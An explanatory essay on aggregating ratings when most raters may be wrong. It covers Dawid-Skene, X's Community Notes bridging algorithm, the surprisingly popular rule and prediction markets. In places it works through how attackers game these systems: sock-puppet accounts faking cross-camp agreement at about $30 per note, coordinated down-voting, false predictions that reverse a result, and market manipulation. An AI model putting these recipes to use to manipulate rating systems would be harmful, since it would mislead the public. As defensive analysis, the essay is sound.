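When nobody knows the right answers, a system can try to infer raters' accuracy from how they agree with each other. Dawid and Skene developed the classic method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for patient records, where several observers may make errors and the true value may be unavailable.

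*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) analyzes a simple version in which each rater's probability of being right is the same for every question. The method starts with guesses at the answers, which can come from a majority vote. It estimates each rater's accuracy from how often they agree with the current guesses, then updates the guesses, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

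This works well when bad raters make unrelated errors. Two experts who are each right 95% of the time will agree about 90% of the time, while a random guesser agrees with anyone only half the time. Gao and Zhou construct an example in which most raters guess at random. Majority vote fails there no matter how many raters there are, but the Dawid-Skene method's error rate shrinks exponentially as the group grows. A single expert among guessers would be much harder to find, because the expert would also agree with everyone else about half the time.

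Dawid-Skene also did well in a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), where two of the twelve annotators were adversarial. With five labels per item, it recovered 94.4% of the correct labels, compared with 87.3% for a majority vote and 88.1% for a simpler weighting by reliability. When mediocre annotators replaced the two adversaries, its lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. However, five of the twelve annotators were experts, so no expert was the only one in the pool.

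Estimating raters' accuracy by starting from the majority vote can go badly wrong when most raters share a mistake. Suppose eleven raters, two of them pharmacists, judge 100 answers. They all judge 80 answers correctly. The other 20 contain a dosing error, and the pharmacists call them unsafe while the other nine raters call them safe. The method estimates that the nine are always right and the pharmacists are right 80% of the time, when the reverse is true.

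Repeating the steps doesn't correct this. Programmers often cap the method's estimates at 99% to avoid infinite weights. With that cap, the method calculates odds of more than 10¹⁶ to 1 that the nine are right about a disputed dose. The false explanation also fits the ratings better than the true one, because it requires only 40 errors (two raters wrong 20 times each) instead of 180. More answers of the same kind would only make the method more confident.

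*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this use of agreement "a popularity contest for labels". Gao and Zhou also show that the data fit equally well if every answer and every rater's accuracy are reversed, so ratings alone can't show which version is true. They resolve this by assuming that the average rater is right more than half the time. This assumption leads to the wrong version on questions that mislead most people.

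The original method can estimate a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can show, for example, that a rater often misses dangerous doses but rarely flags safe ones. That helps only if the method can identify which doses are dangerous. Gao and Zhou found that Dawid-Skene is more sensitive than majority vote to errors in its assumptions. *AGORA* (2026), which examines ways to combine scores from AI judges, points out one such error: the method sorts items into a fixed set of classes even when quality varies continuously.

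Attackers can also exploit agreement by voting with the majority on lopsided questions, where a lie would change nothing, and lying only on close ones. The method then rates them as reliable and gives their lies more weight. The Influence Limiter would have given them almost no influence for most of those easy votes, but it works only when the right answers are available.

Even a few known answers can help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI judges, recommends using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes. In the example, checking one of the 20 disputed answers against a dosing table would show that the two pharmacists were right and the other nine were wrong. But if the company checked ten of the 100 answers at random, it would have about a 10% chance of missing all 20 disputed ones.

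## Requiring agreement between opposing camps: Community Notes

Spot checks need a judge whose verdict the raters will accept, and in political disputes there often isn't one. Community Notes, X's program for correcting misleading posts, instead uses past ratings to learn which contributors tend to disagree with each other. X shows a note publicly only if people from both camps find it helpful, an approach researchers call *bridging*.

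X, then called Twitter, launched Community Notes in 2021 as Birdwatch. The program began with a simple majority rule and switched to bridging on February 28, 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar programs. X publishes the program's code and ratings, so researchers can rerun the algorithm on real ratings and see how attacks and dissent affect the results.

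### How the algorithm separates quality from viewpoint

Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe how the algorithm predicts each rating. Several of them work on Community Notes at xAI. The prediction is a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = global average + rater tendency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

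The global average reflects how favorable ratings are overall, and the rater tendency reflects how generously one person rates. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint, which is a positive or negative number. The product of the two viewpoints raises the predicted rating if their signs match and lowers it if they differ. The algorithm infers viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, without predefined camps, and the main line of disagreement is usually political.

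Note quality is the support that the other terms can't explain. X shows a note if its quality exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40.

The algorithm chooses the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty on large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for quality and 0.03 for viewpoint. When either quality or viewpoint could explain a note's support, the lighter penalty favors the viewpoint explanation.

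Once each rater's viewpoint and tendency are known, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line. Each rater is a point on a graph, with the rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and the rating, minus the global average and the rater's tendency, on the vertical axis. The average and the tendency are each typically about 0.17, so a helpful rating of 1 becomes 0.66 and a not-helpful rating of 0 becomes −0.34. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's viewpoint, and the line's height at viewpoint zero is the note's quality.

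Suppose 70 people rate a note, which is about the average number, and everyone's viewpoint is either 0.5 or −0.5. The table shows the line that fits best when the penalties are included.

| Ratings | Note viewpoint (slope) | Note quality (height at zero) | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 helpful from one camp | 0.69 | 0.28 | No |
| 35 helpful from each camp | 0 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 35 helpful from one camp, 35 not helpful from the other | 0.89 | 0.14 | No |
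| 66 helpful from one camp, 4 helpful from the other | 0.35 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 66 helpful from one camp, 4 not helpful from the other | 0.81 | 0.21 | No |

Under a majority rule, the note with 70 helpful ratings from one camp would win unanimously. But all 70 ratings come from the same viewpoint, so a steep line fits them about as well as a flat one, and the penalties favor the steep line. That line's height at viewpoint zero is too low for the note to appear. When both camps approve of a note, only a flat line fits the ratings, so all the support counts as quality.

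The last two rows show how much influence bridging can give to a few people. With 66 supporters in one camp, four raters from the other camp decide whether the note appears. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, so this note only just qualifies.

### Experts who don't form a camp

Pharmacists get no such boost, because they are spread across both political camps. If each camp supplies half of the 70 ratings and the same share of each camp, h, finds the note helpful, the line is flat and the note's quality is

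(h − 0.34) / 1.15,

which reaches 0.40 when h is 80%. Suppose a note gives a dangerous dose and two of every eleven raters are pharmacists who object. The other 82% approve, the quality is 0.42, and X shows the note.

A slightly larger group of objectors could block the note, whereas under majority rule they would need half the votes. But it is also harder to get a note approved. If the pharmacists support a correct note that everyone else rejects, they have to persuade enough people to reach 80%.

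Raters can also attach reasons to their votes. If a note gets many tags such as "Sources not included or unreliable", X can raise its threshold to 0.5, which would take about 92% support to reach in this example. This makes specific objections count for more than votes alone. But attackers can choose the same tags, and Selvam and colleagues point out that this could reduce the number of votes they need.

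An objection can even raise a note's quality score. Suppose 69 raters with viewpoint 0.5 find a note helpful, and one more rater, with viewpoint 1, spots an error in it. If this rater votes "helpful", the note's quality is 0.29. If the rater votes "not helpful", it is 0.33, because a low point at the far end tilts the line and raises its height at zero. Selvam and colleagues proved that this can happen when a note's supporters are tightly clustered and the objector is more extreme than they are. They consider it arguably undesirable. It is plainly bad for a correct minority, since the people best placed to correct a camp's mistakes may belong to that camp.

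A second viewpoint dimension might help if it separated pharmacists from other raters. A note that only non-pharmacists liked would then count as one-sided. But *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X keeps a single dimension "to avoid overfitting". Most people rate fewer than 1% of notes, which leaves little data for estimating more dimensions. Selvam and colleagues add that the algorithm might bridge differences in taste, such as whether people like humor in a note.

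### Good notes that never appear

In data from January 2025, only 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had "helpful" status, even though 59.7% of all ratings were "helpful". Another 4.0% had "not helpful" status, and the remaining 88.1% still needed more ratings. Many of the hidden notes were surely poor or unnecessary, so these figures don't show how many correct notes bridging holds back. But Truong and colleagues cite earlier research which found that 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them.

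The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, explains that some waiting notes have too few ratings. Others have dozens, perhaps mostly positive, but have support from only one side. The algorithm blocks these notes unless raters from the other side also support them. If one camp refuses to accept a true correction, the note stays hidden however good its evidence is.

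Notes with few ratings wait partly because of the penalties. X applies the same total penalty to every note, which pulls the quality score of a note with few ratings strongly toward zero. By the line-fitting arithmetic, a note that everyone in both camps likes still needs about 16 ratings to reach 0.40. This protects against lucky or dishonest early votes but also delays notes that are obviously right.

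In the R Street Institute's data, the median wait among notes that got a verdict was about six hours, and the mean was 21 to 22 hours. The slowest tenth took about 45 hours or more. For earlier years, Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a note appeared.

X has tried to speed this up since late 2025 by running a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main algorithm's initial evaluation, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). The paper proposes going further by publishing a note when its evidence matches what the algorithm accepted as sufficient for earlier notes. It also points out that nobody has formally characterized what bridging guarantees. Researchers have to find the limits of Community Notes by experiment, whereas the Influence Limiter has a proven cap on the damage that n fake accounts can do.

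Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated notes because their true quality is known. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, only 1.3% of the helpful notes went unpublished. They then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings as sparse as on X. Even without attackers or polarization, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of helpful notes. When raters differed greatly in how generously they rated, it failed to publish more than 80%.

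The contrast suggests that sparse data, more than the bridging requirement, keeps good notes hidden. The simulated raters and notes matched the algorithm's assumptions, including that viewpoints differ along a single dimension, so the test, if anything, favored the algorithm.

Raters' time is therefore the scarce resource, and AI has increased the demand for it. Since late 2025, AI accounts have written notes that human contributors rate alongside those written by people. In the R Street Institute's data, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. AI notes took 304 ratings for each note shown, compared with 908 for human notes. But raters also marked AI notes as unnecessary more than 277,000 times, taking time they could have spent on other notes.

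The R Street Institute suggests sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. That would probably get more corrections published per rating. It would also lengthen the wait for a newcomer who noticed something established writers missed.

### Voting good notes down

Attackers can exploit the high bar for approval by voting against notes they want to hide. Truong and colleagues simulated raters who behaved honestly except when a helpful note favored the side they opposed. To keep 90% of the targeted notes hidden, 5% to 19% of raters had to be dishonest, depending on how polarized the other raters were and which notes those raters chose to rate. Helpful notes favoring the attackers' own side were largely unaffected.

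X filters out raters whose votes match the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. In a simulation where dishonest raters voted against helpful notes on both sides, this filter worked well when those raters were rare. Once they made up around 12% of all raters, they began to change the verdicts. The filter then stopped excluding them, and nearly every helpful note disappeared.

The filter can also remove a correct minority. A pharmacist who mostly rates notes about medicines would fail the test if they correctly disagreed with the majority on more than a third of those notes.

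On X, which has more than a million raters, 5% would be over 50,000 people. But the simulation assigned raters to notes at random, while real contributors choose what to rate. On a note with 70 ratings, 5% to 19% is about 4 to 13 people, so a campaign against a few notes could need far fewer than 50,000 people.

The news outlet Indicator found what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts were active on 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others linked to the Conservative Party. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts and repeatedly wrote notes saying that no correction was needed. An unusually high share of the corrective notes lost their helpful status. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts.

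Larger groups have organized openly. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned helpful status in about three hours. The person who posted the claim then asked more than 160,000 subscribers to a channel on the messaging app Telegram to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day it lost its status. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and one other.

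Neither case proves that the campaign caused the notes to disappear. Notes attract more ratings once they become visible, and some lose their status because ordinary contributors object to them. Indicator says that some of the pro-Conservative group's arguments against the notes had merit, so a rule that discarded the group's votes would sometimes have discarded a correct objection.

### A few very active raters

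Even without a campaign, a small number of contributors have much of the influence. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people and found that roughly 20% of the raters gave 80% of the ratings. The most active tenth were also the most politically one-sided, at least on posts by accounts with a known party affiliation.

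Nudo and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without the most active raters. When they removed ten raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes on display, or 3.0%, lost their "helpful" status. Another 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" status.

This is a large effect for ten people, but it doesn't show that they had distorted anything. Removing them also removes many ratings, and the penalties pull notes with few ratings back below the threshold. Some of the 4,587 notes may have been good ones that appeared only because someone rated them.

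Nudo and colleagues suggest capping how much any one person can contribute or giving very active raters less weight. X already recalculates each note's quality without the most active 0.1% of raters and asks for more ratings if the result is too low. This limits the influence of a few very active raters, whatever their motives, but the ratings of a specialist who conscientiously rates every note about medicines may also stop counting when a note is borderline.

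### Faking agreement between camps

Bridging treats identical votes differently depending on who casts them, as any rule must to tell experts from attackers. But the algorithm distinguishes raters only by their past votes, which attackers can choose strategically. Selvam and colleagues studied an attack in which one group controls several accounts, builds rating histories that make them look like members of opposing camps, and then uses them all to support the same note. The algorithm counts this as agreement between people who usually disagree.

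Using real ratings, they calculated how many extra votes such a group would need to push each hidden note above the threshold. Among notes with below-median quality scores, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten extra votes. That figure assumes the accounts can take up any viewpoint found among real raters. With the narrower range of viewpoints that their simulated accounts reached, it was 7.0%. Notes closer to the threshold were easier to push over it, and fewer than ten votes were never enough for notes that the algorithm had clearly rejected.

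Manipulating one note would cost about $30, by one estimate. Nearly all of that would pay for ten phone numbers at $3 a month each, because X requires every contributor to have a verified number. The estimate leaves out some obstacles. Accounts must be at least six months old, so an attacker has to plan ahead, and X looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes. An attacker who reused the accounts would pay less per note but would be easier to catch.

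The attack requires few resources partly because a viewpoint is easy to fake. In Community Notes, an account can acquire a camp's viewpoint just by voting as that camp would, whereas under the Influence Limiter an account gains influence only by making predictions more accurate.

Selvam and colleagues found that the same method could also remove displayed notes, with a handful of votes pushing many of them below the threshold. X makes this slightly harder by sometimes keeping a note up until its quality score falls to 0.39.

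### Checking against solicited ratings

Some obvious defenses would slow down good notes as well as bad ones. Selvam and colleagues point out that raising the threshold or the minimum number of ratings conflicts with the aim of showing many good notes quickly. Tests to keep out bots would discourage people from rating, and stricter identity checks would shut out some legitimate contributors.

X instead adopted a defense based on whether it had requested a rating. Many people rate notes they come across while using the app, but X also requests ratings through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. The new check recalculates a note's quality score from the requested ratings alone. If that score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note.

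Attackers can choose which notes to target, but they can't make X ask them about those notes. If X asked 1% of eligible contributors about each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of votes into the sample, raising the estimated cost from about $30 to about $3,000 per note. Ordinary contributors could still rate any note they liked.

The check can work against experts. Pharmacists who search for notes about medicines volunteer their ratings, as attackers do. If they support a technical correction that the solicited raters don't understand, the two scores will differ and the note may stay hidden. Soliciting ratings from people with relevant knowledge could reduce this problem, but the system would first have to identify them.

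The check also doesn't help when attackers vote down a good note, as the groups on X and Telegram were trying to do. It can stop a note from appearing, but it doesn't restore one that has been voted down.

### Giving more weight to raters who track quality

Once the standard algorithm has allowed for tendency and viewpoint, it gives everyone's rating the same weight. Goyal and colleagues propose changing this by adding one number per rater, called *quality sensitivity*:

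predicted rating = global average + rater tendency + (quality sensitivity × note quality) + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The standard algorithm in effect sets everyone's sensitivity to 1. The new method estimates each person's sensitivity from how closely their past ratings follow the notes' quality scores, after subtracting what their tendency and viewpoint explain. It then recalculates the quality scores, giving more weight to raters with higher sensitivity, and repeats both steps for five rounds. Like the Dawid-Skene method, it learns reliability from agreement, but it first removes agreement that comes from political loyalty.

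A simpler method without that precaution would give more weight to anyone whose ratings are easy to predict. Goyal and colleagues found that this favors extreme partisans, because they vote reliably with their side. Moderate raters, and people whose opinions don't fit on a single political scale, would lose influence.

They tested their method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Sensitivity seems to be a real and stable trait. For people with at least 500 ratings, estimates from two random halves of their ratings correlated at 0.89. Among all raters with at least 20 ratings, the correlation was only 0.41, so the estimates are much less reliable for newcomers.

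The method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard algorithm to come equally close to a note's later score. Most notes on X are waiting for ratings, so this reduction could matter a great deal. However, Goyal and colleagues compared each algorithm with its own later scores, not with the truth. They acknowledge that the test wouldn't reveal an algorithm that settled quickly on a wrong answer.

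The new method also resisted simulated attacks better than the standard algorithm. Goyal and colleagues simulated 100 groups of real raters with established records giving the lowest rating to good notes from the opposing side. The new method reduced the movement in the targeted notes' scores by 8% when each group had 10 members, 39% when it had 40, and 31% when it had 80.

### Does this help a correct minority?

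Raters get a higher quality sensitivity when they agree with quality scores estimated from everybody's ratings. Suppose a pharmacist rates 100 notes, each with a score of either 0.5 or −0.5. The pharmacist's adjusted ratings match the scores exactly on 80 notes and are the exact opposite on the other 20, which concern doses and which the crowd gets wrong. With the settings Goyal and colleagues used, the pharmacist's sensitivity would be about 0.63, among the lowest 5% in their data. A rater who made the same mistakes as the crowd would get 1.

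Goyal and colleagues address this objection. If a rater disagrees with the crowd for political reasons, the viewpoint term accounts for the disagreement and the rater's sensitivity doesn't fall. If a domain expert spots a real flaw, the expert's sensitivity will rise once later ratings confirm it. They note that this increase depends on the quality score eventually moving toward the expert's position.

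In the example, the pharmacist's sensitivity would return to 1 if the scores of the 20 disputed notes reversed. But the crowd has to change its mind first, and until then the pharmacist has less influence over the outcome than under the standard algorithm. X also locks a note's status after two weeks, so a pharmacist vindicated later than that would regain influence over future notes, but the old note's status would stay wrong.

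The method may therefore suit people who are right a little early, such as those who recognize a false rumor hours before everyone else. It works against people who remain a minority because most raters lack the training the subject requires. It could also leave them less time to persuade anyone, because it reaches a verdict with fewer ratings.

Even raters with excellent records gain little extra weight. In the election data, the top 1% of raters had about 1.45 times the standard weight, so two ordinary raters could outvote one of them. The bottom 1% had 0.48 times the standard weight or less, so the method lowers the weight of poor raters more than it raises the weight of good ones. Under the optimal weights from jury theory, by contrast, the expert in the earlier example could outvote seven ordinary raters.

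Goyal and colleagues ran one test against known answers, using simulated ratings. When 30% of the raters were partisan, random or indiscriminate, the new method's error was about a quarter lower than the standard algorithm's, which shows that the method can find bad raters. But the good raters were all equally sensitive to quality, and none knew anything that the others didn't, so the test doesn't show whether the method can find experts.

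Attackers could build up sensitivity before they cheat, as they could with any track record. They could also work together to shift the scores the method uses to judge everyone. One countermeasure Goyal and colleagues discuss is to start new raters near zero influence instead of at the standard weight. As with the Influence Limiter, new experts and fake accounts alike would then have to earn their weight, but here they would earn it by agreeing with the crowd.

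## Evidence that separates experts from attackers: predictions, stakes and spot checks

Track-record systems and Community Notes both assess raters by their earlier ratings, so neither helps a pharmacist whose first warning is the one that matters. A system can instead collect more information about the question itself by asking raters to predict what others will say, letting them bet money on the answer, or having someone trustworthy check a few items.

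### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a rule that can find the right answer when most people are wrong, even without any information about the people answering. Each person answers the question and estimates what share of the others will give each answer. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted.

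Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who know this also expect most people to get it wrong. So both groups predict a high share of yes votes. The actual share is lower than the average prediction, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

Votes alone can't settle such questions, and asking people how confident they are doesn't reliably help. To prove this, Prelec and colleagues compare the Philadelphia question with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). They model each question with ideal respondents who reason perfectly from what they know. The two models produce identical votes and confidence levels, but the right answers differ.

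| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The predictions differ because the respondents know how people would vote in each possible case. They know that 95% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67% if it weren't. Nobody is certain which case is real, so every prediction falls between those two figures, and the actual 67% is below every prediction. For Columbia, 67% would say yes if it were the capital and 17% if it weren't, so the actual 67% is above every prediction.

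The same reasoning covers any question where an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. Prelec and colleagues prove that with enough respondents, the rule always picks the best answer given the evidence those people have. The proof assumes that respondents answer honestly, form their opinions separately, and know how often people would vote each way in each case. The rule can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

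Real people only roughly fit these assumptions, but across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, so the rule's answer could seldom differ from the majority's.

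The art questions show most clearly how the surprisingly popular rule helps a correct minority. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they tend to guess a low price for a work they don't recognize. When a work's true price was $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the support needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

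Rough predictions can also work. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) asked 720 online workers to compare countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. The workers also predicted which item others would choose most often, or how others would rank the items, without estimating percentages. Combining these predictions with the votes gave better results than standard voting rules, even where the votes and the predictions were each no better than random guesses.

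The rule could let the two pharmacists prevail over the other nine raters. Suppose the nine predict that 5% of raters will call the painkiller answer unsafe, and the pharmacists, who know how few people would notice the error, predict 15%. The average prediction is about 7%, but the actual share is two in eleven, or 18%, so "unsafe" wins.

### How attackers can reverse the result

An attacker can exploit the same rule. Suppose the painkiller answer is safe and ten honest raters say so, each predicting that 5% of raters will call it unsafe. One attacker calls it unsafe and predicts that nobody else will. The actual share calling it unsafe is then 9%, above the average prediction of 4.5%, so one attacker blocks a good answer. Blocking it under majority vote would take six of the eleven raters.

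Eleven raters are too few for the rule's guarantee to apply, but attackers can also defeat it in a large crowd. Suppose an answer is dangerous, 40% of honest raters say so, and their average prediction is that 30% will. "Unsafe" should win. The attackers want the answer to stay online, so they vote "safe" and predict that 100% of raters will vote "unsafe". If they make up a share *a* of the pool, then:

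- the actual share of "unsafe" votes is 0.40 × (1 − a)
- the average prediction is 0.30 × (1 − a) + a

With 5% attackers, the actual share for "unsafe" is 38% and the predicted share is 33.5%, so "unsafe" still wins. With 10%, the actual share is 36% and the predicted share is 37%, so "safe" wins. The result reverses once attackers exceed one in eleven (about 9%).

Most of the damage comes from the false predictions, which let each attacker in this example cancel ten honest raters. If the attackers voted "safe" but predicted 30% like everyone else, they would need more than 25% of the pool. If the honest vote share exceeds the honest prediction by a margin m, attackers who falsify their predictions this way need only m/(1 + m) of the pool.

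The earlier argument about attackers and dissenters also applies to predictions, because attackers can fake them. Predictions help a correct minority by giving small groups more influence, but this also helps small groups of liars.

MIT's news article *Better wisdom from crowds* (2017) describes subverting the rule as conceivable but very hard. That seems too optimistic, because the attackers in the example only need to know which answer they want to defeat.

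Prelec and colleagues warn that someone might submit a dishonest prediction. To discourage this, they suggest the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring system that rewards people for accurate predictions and for choosing answers that prove surprisingly popular. This gives a paid survey respondent a reason to be honest, but it would do little to deter a seller who makes more from a dangerous product than the survey pays.

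Researchers don't appear to have tested the rule against deliberate attackers. In the closest work, a theoretical paper called *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, Schoenebeck and Tao (2021) study voters who care about the outcome and may coordinate their lies. Their main change to the rule is to compare the vote with the median prediction instead of the average.

If every honest rater in the example predicted 30% and attackers were a minority, the median prediction would stay at 30% however extreme the attackers' predictions were. The attackers would then have to push the vote share below 30%, which takes more than 25% of the pool instead of 9%. In practice honest predictions vary, so attackers could move the median somewhat and might need a smaller share of the pool.

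Schoenebeck and Tao's full method does better. Voters state whether they would support one side regardless of what others know. For those who would, the method counts a vote for that side and fills in the prediction that helps that side most. These partisans gain nothing by lying, because no lie could help their side more.

The other voters allow for the partisans when they make their predictions. Suppose 20% of the pool always votes "safe" and everyone knows it. Honest raters then lower their prediction of "unsafe" votes from 30% to 24%. The actual share is 32%, which is higher than predicted, so "unsafe" wins. In a large enough group, this works as long as neither side's partisans make up half the voters.

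However, voters have to know how many partisans there are on each side. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that without such common knowledge, no method can both withstand coordinated lying and reliably choose what a fully informed majority would want. A hiring committee may know its members well enough, but honest raters on a site where anyone can open accounts don't know how many attackers there are.

### Applying the rule to language models

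Language models often answer the same questions, so a system can learn how their answers are related without asking for predictions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses past answers to calculate, for example, how often model A answers yes when model B does, and treats this figure as B's prediction about A.

The original surprisingly popular rule did worse than majority vote in this setting. Ai and colleagues simulated four models that answered two-choice questions correctly 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Majority vote was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the surprisingly popular rule.

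In an example from the paper, two models are always right and two guess at random. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. The reliable models' agreement is predictable because they always agree with each other, so the rule gives it less credit and picks the wrong answer.

Ai and colleagues therefore reversed the rule. Their version uses the prediction each model would have made if it had given a different answer. This favors groups of models that regularly agree, and it was right 90.5% of the time in the simulation. The method assumes that every model does at least as well as random guessing and that the models' errors are independent given the right answer.

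The improvement was smaller with real models. Ai and colleagues combined four models, including GPT-4o, all much weaker than current ones. Their best method used the log-odds weights from jury theory and estimated each model's accuracy from its agreement with the others.

| Test | Majority vote | Reversed rule | Estimated log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which response people prefer | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% |
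| Multiple-choice exam questions | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Exam questions on which at least two models made the same mistake | 17.2% | 18.7% | 24.8% |

The last row matters most for a correct minority. The weights helped there, but the combined answer was still wrong three times out of four. The methods also have no protection against attackers. They reward models that regularly agree, so several copies of one corrupted model could gain extra influence.

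### Betting on the answer

Raters lose nothing by making false predictions, so another approach is to make them risk something. In a *prediction market*, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 20 cents implies an estimated probability of about 20%. Anyone who thinks the probability is higher can expect to profit by buying, which raises the price.

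Suppose a company opens a market on whether a later check will find the painkiller answer unsafe. An automated trader sells "yes" and "no" shares under the constant product rule, which *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) explains in detail. The trader starts with 2,000 yes shares and 500 no shares. The price of a yes share is the number of no shares divided by the total, so it starts at 20 cents.

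1. A pharmacist spends $500 on yes shares.
2. The automated trader turns the $500 into 500 shares of each kind, so it now holds 2,500 yes and 1,000 no shares.
3. It hands over enough yes shares to bring the product of its two holdings back to the original 1,000,000. That leaves it with 1,000 yes shares, and the pharmacist gets 1,500.
4. The price is now 1,000/2,000, or 50 cents.

One pharmacist has raised the market's estimate from 20% to 50% without a track record or anyone else's agreement. If the check finds the answer unsafe, the pharmacist receives $1,500, a profit of $1,000.

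An attacker who makes the same trade against a safe answer loses the $500. Someone who knows the answer is safe can then buy "no" shares until the price is back at 20 cents, and will make $500 when the market pays out. The attacker's loss therefore becomes the reward for correcting the price. A major advantage over most rating systems is that splitting the $500 among a hundred fake accounts wouldn't help the attacker, because the price depends only on the total spent.

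In a prediction market, people gain influence by staking money, with no cap on how much influence anyone can have. Those who turn out to be right get their money back with a profit.

### Do traders correct manipulated prices?

In theory, manipulators can make prediction market prices more accurate. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a trader who wants the price to reach a certain target. Other traders who don't know the target can still allow for the average manipulator's bias, so that bias doesn't affect the price. Uncertainty about the target also makes informed trading more profitable, so traders put more effort into finding the truth. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post about this work, predicts that a real-money market will become more accurate as more rich people try to manipulate it, provided almost anyone can trade.

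According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), traders in some early laboratory experiments in 2006 anticipated manipulators' biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate. Documented attempts to manipulate real markets affected prices only briefly. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that these attempts are hard to judge because nobody knows what the price would otherwise have been.

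Researchers ran a randomized experiment in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users trade with play money that they could convert into charitable donations. In each market, the researchers either bought enough shares to raise the price by five percentage points, bought enough to lower it by five, or did nothing. This created an average gap of ten points between the raised and lowered markets.

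The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, by which time other traders had undone less than half of the manipulation.

Markets with an above-median number of traders recovered faster, undoing 33% of the change within a week, compared with 17% in the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, undid 47%, compared with 23% for other markets. Rasooly and Rozzi think this is because traders in those markets could compare the price with an outside estimate. The differences fit their theory, but the statistical evidence for most of them is fairly weak.

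They repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars. The trades cost $15.72 on average and moved prices by four points. Traders seemed to correct these prices faster, but some of the effect remained after six days.

The theory and the experiment may both be right, but about different markets. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any play-money market that would have cost more than the equivalent of $2 to move by five points, and the average play-money market in their experiment had only 27 traders. Few people have a reason to study the questions in such small markets closely. A company's internal market on whether a model is safe might be just as small, so these results are a better guide to it than results from large election markets.

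Slow correction can also help a correct minority. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who took the market price as evidence were slower to reverse a manipulated price, and those who adopted it completely never did. But the same trust in prices would also preserve the effect of a pharmacist's correct trade. Traders can't learn from informed trades and ignore false ones unless they can tell the two apart.

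### Wealth and questions that never resolve

Betting favors people with money. A pharmacist with $50 to spend could raise the price in the example only from 20% to 23%. Undoing a false trade can also take more money than making it. The attacker moved the price from 20% to 50% with $500, but the trader who moved it back needed $1,000 and had to wait for the check to recover it. An attacker who would earn $10,000 from a wrong decision would still profit after losing $500 to cause it.

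Moving a prominent market costs far more. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, matched 173.7 million trades on Polymarket, a large prediction site, with news articles that quoted its odds. They divided the typical cost of a five-point move by the chance that the news would cite the market within a week. This expected cost per citation was about $0.7 million to $1.0 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because journalists rarely quote the ones that are cheap to move. A government or a well-funded campaign can afford that, though most traders can't.

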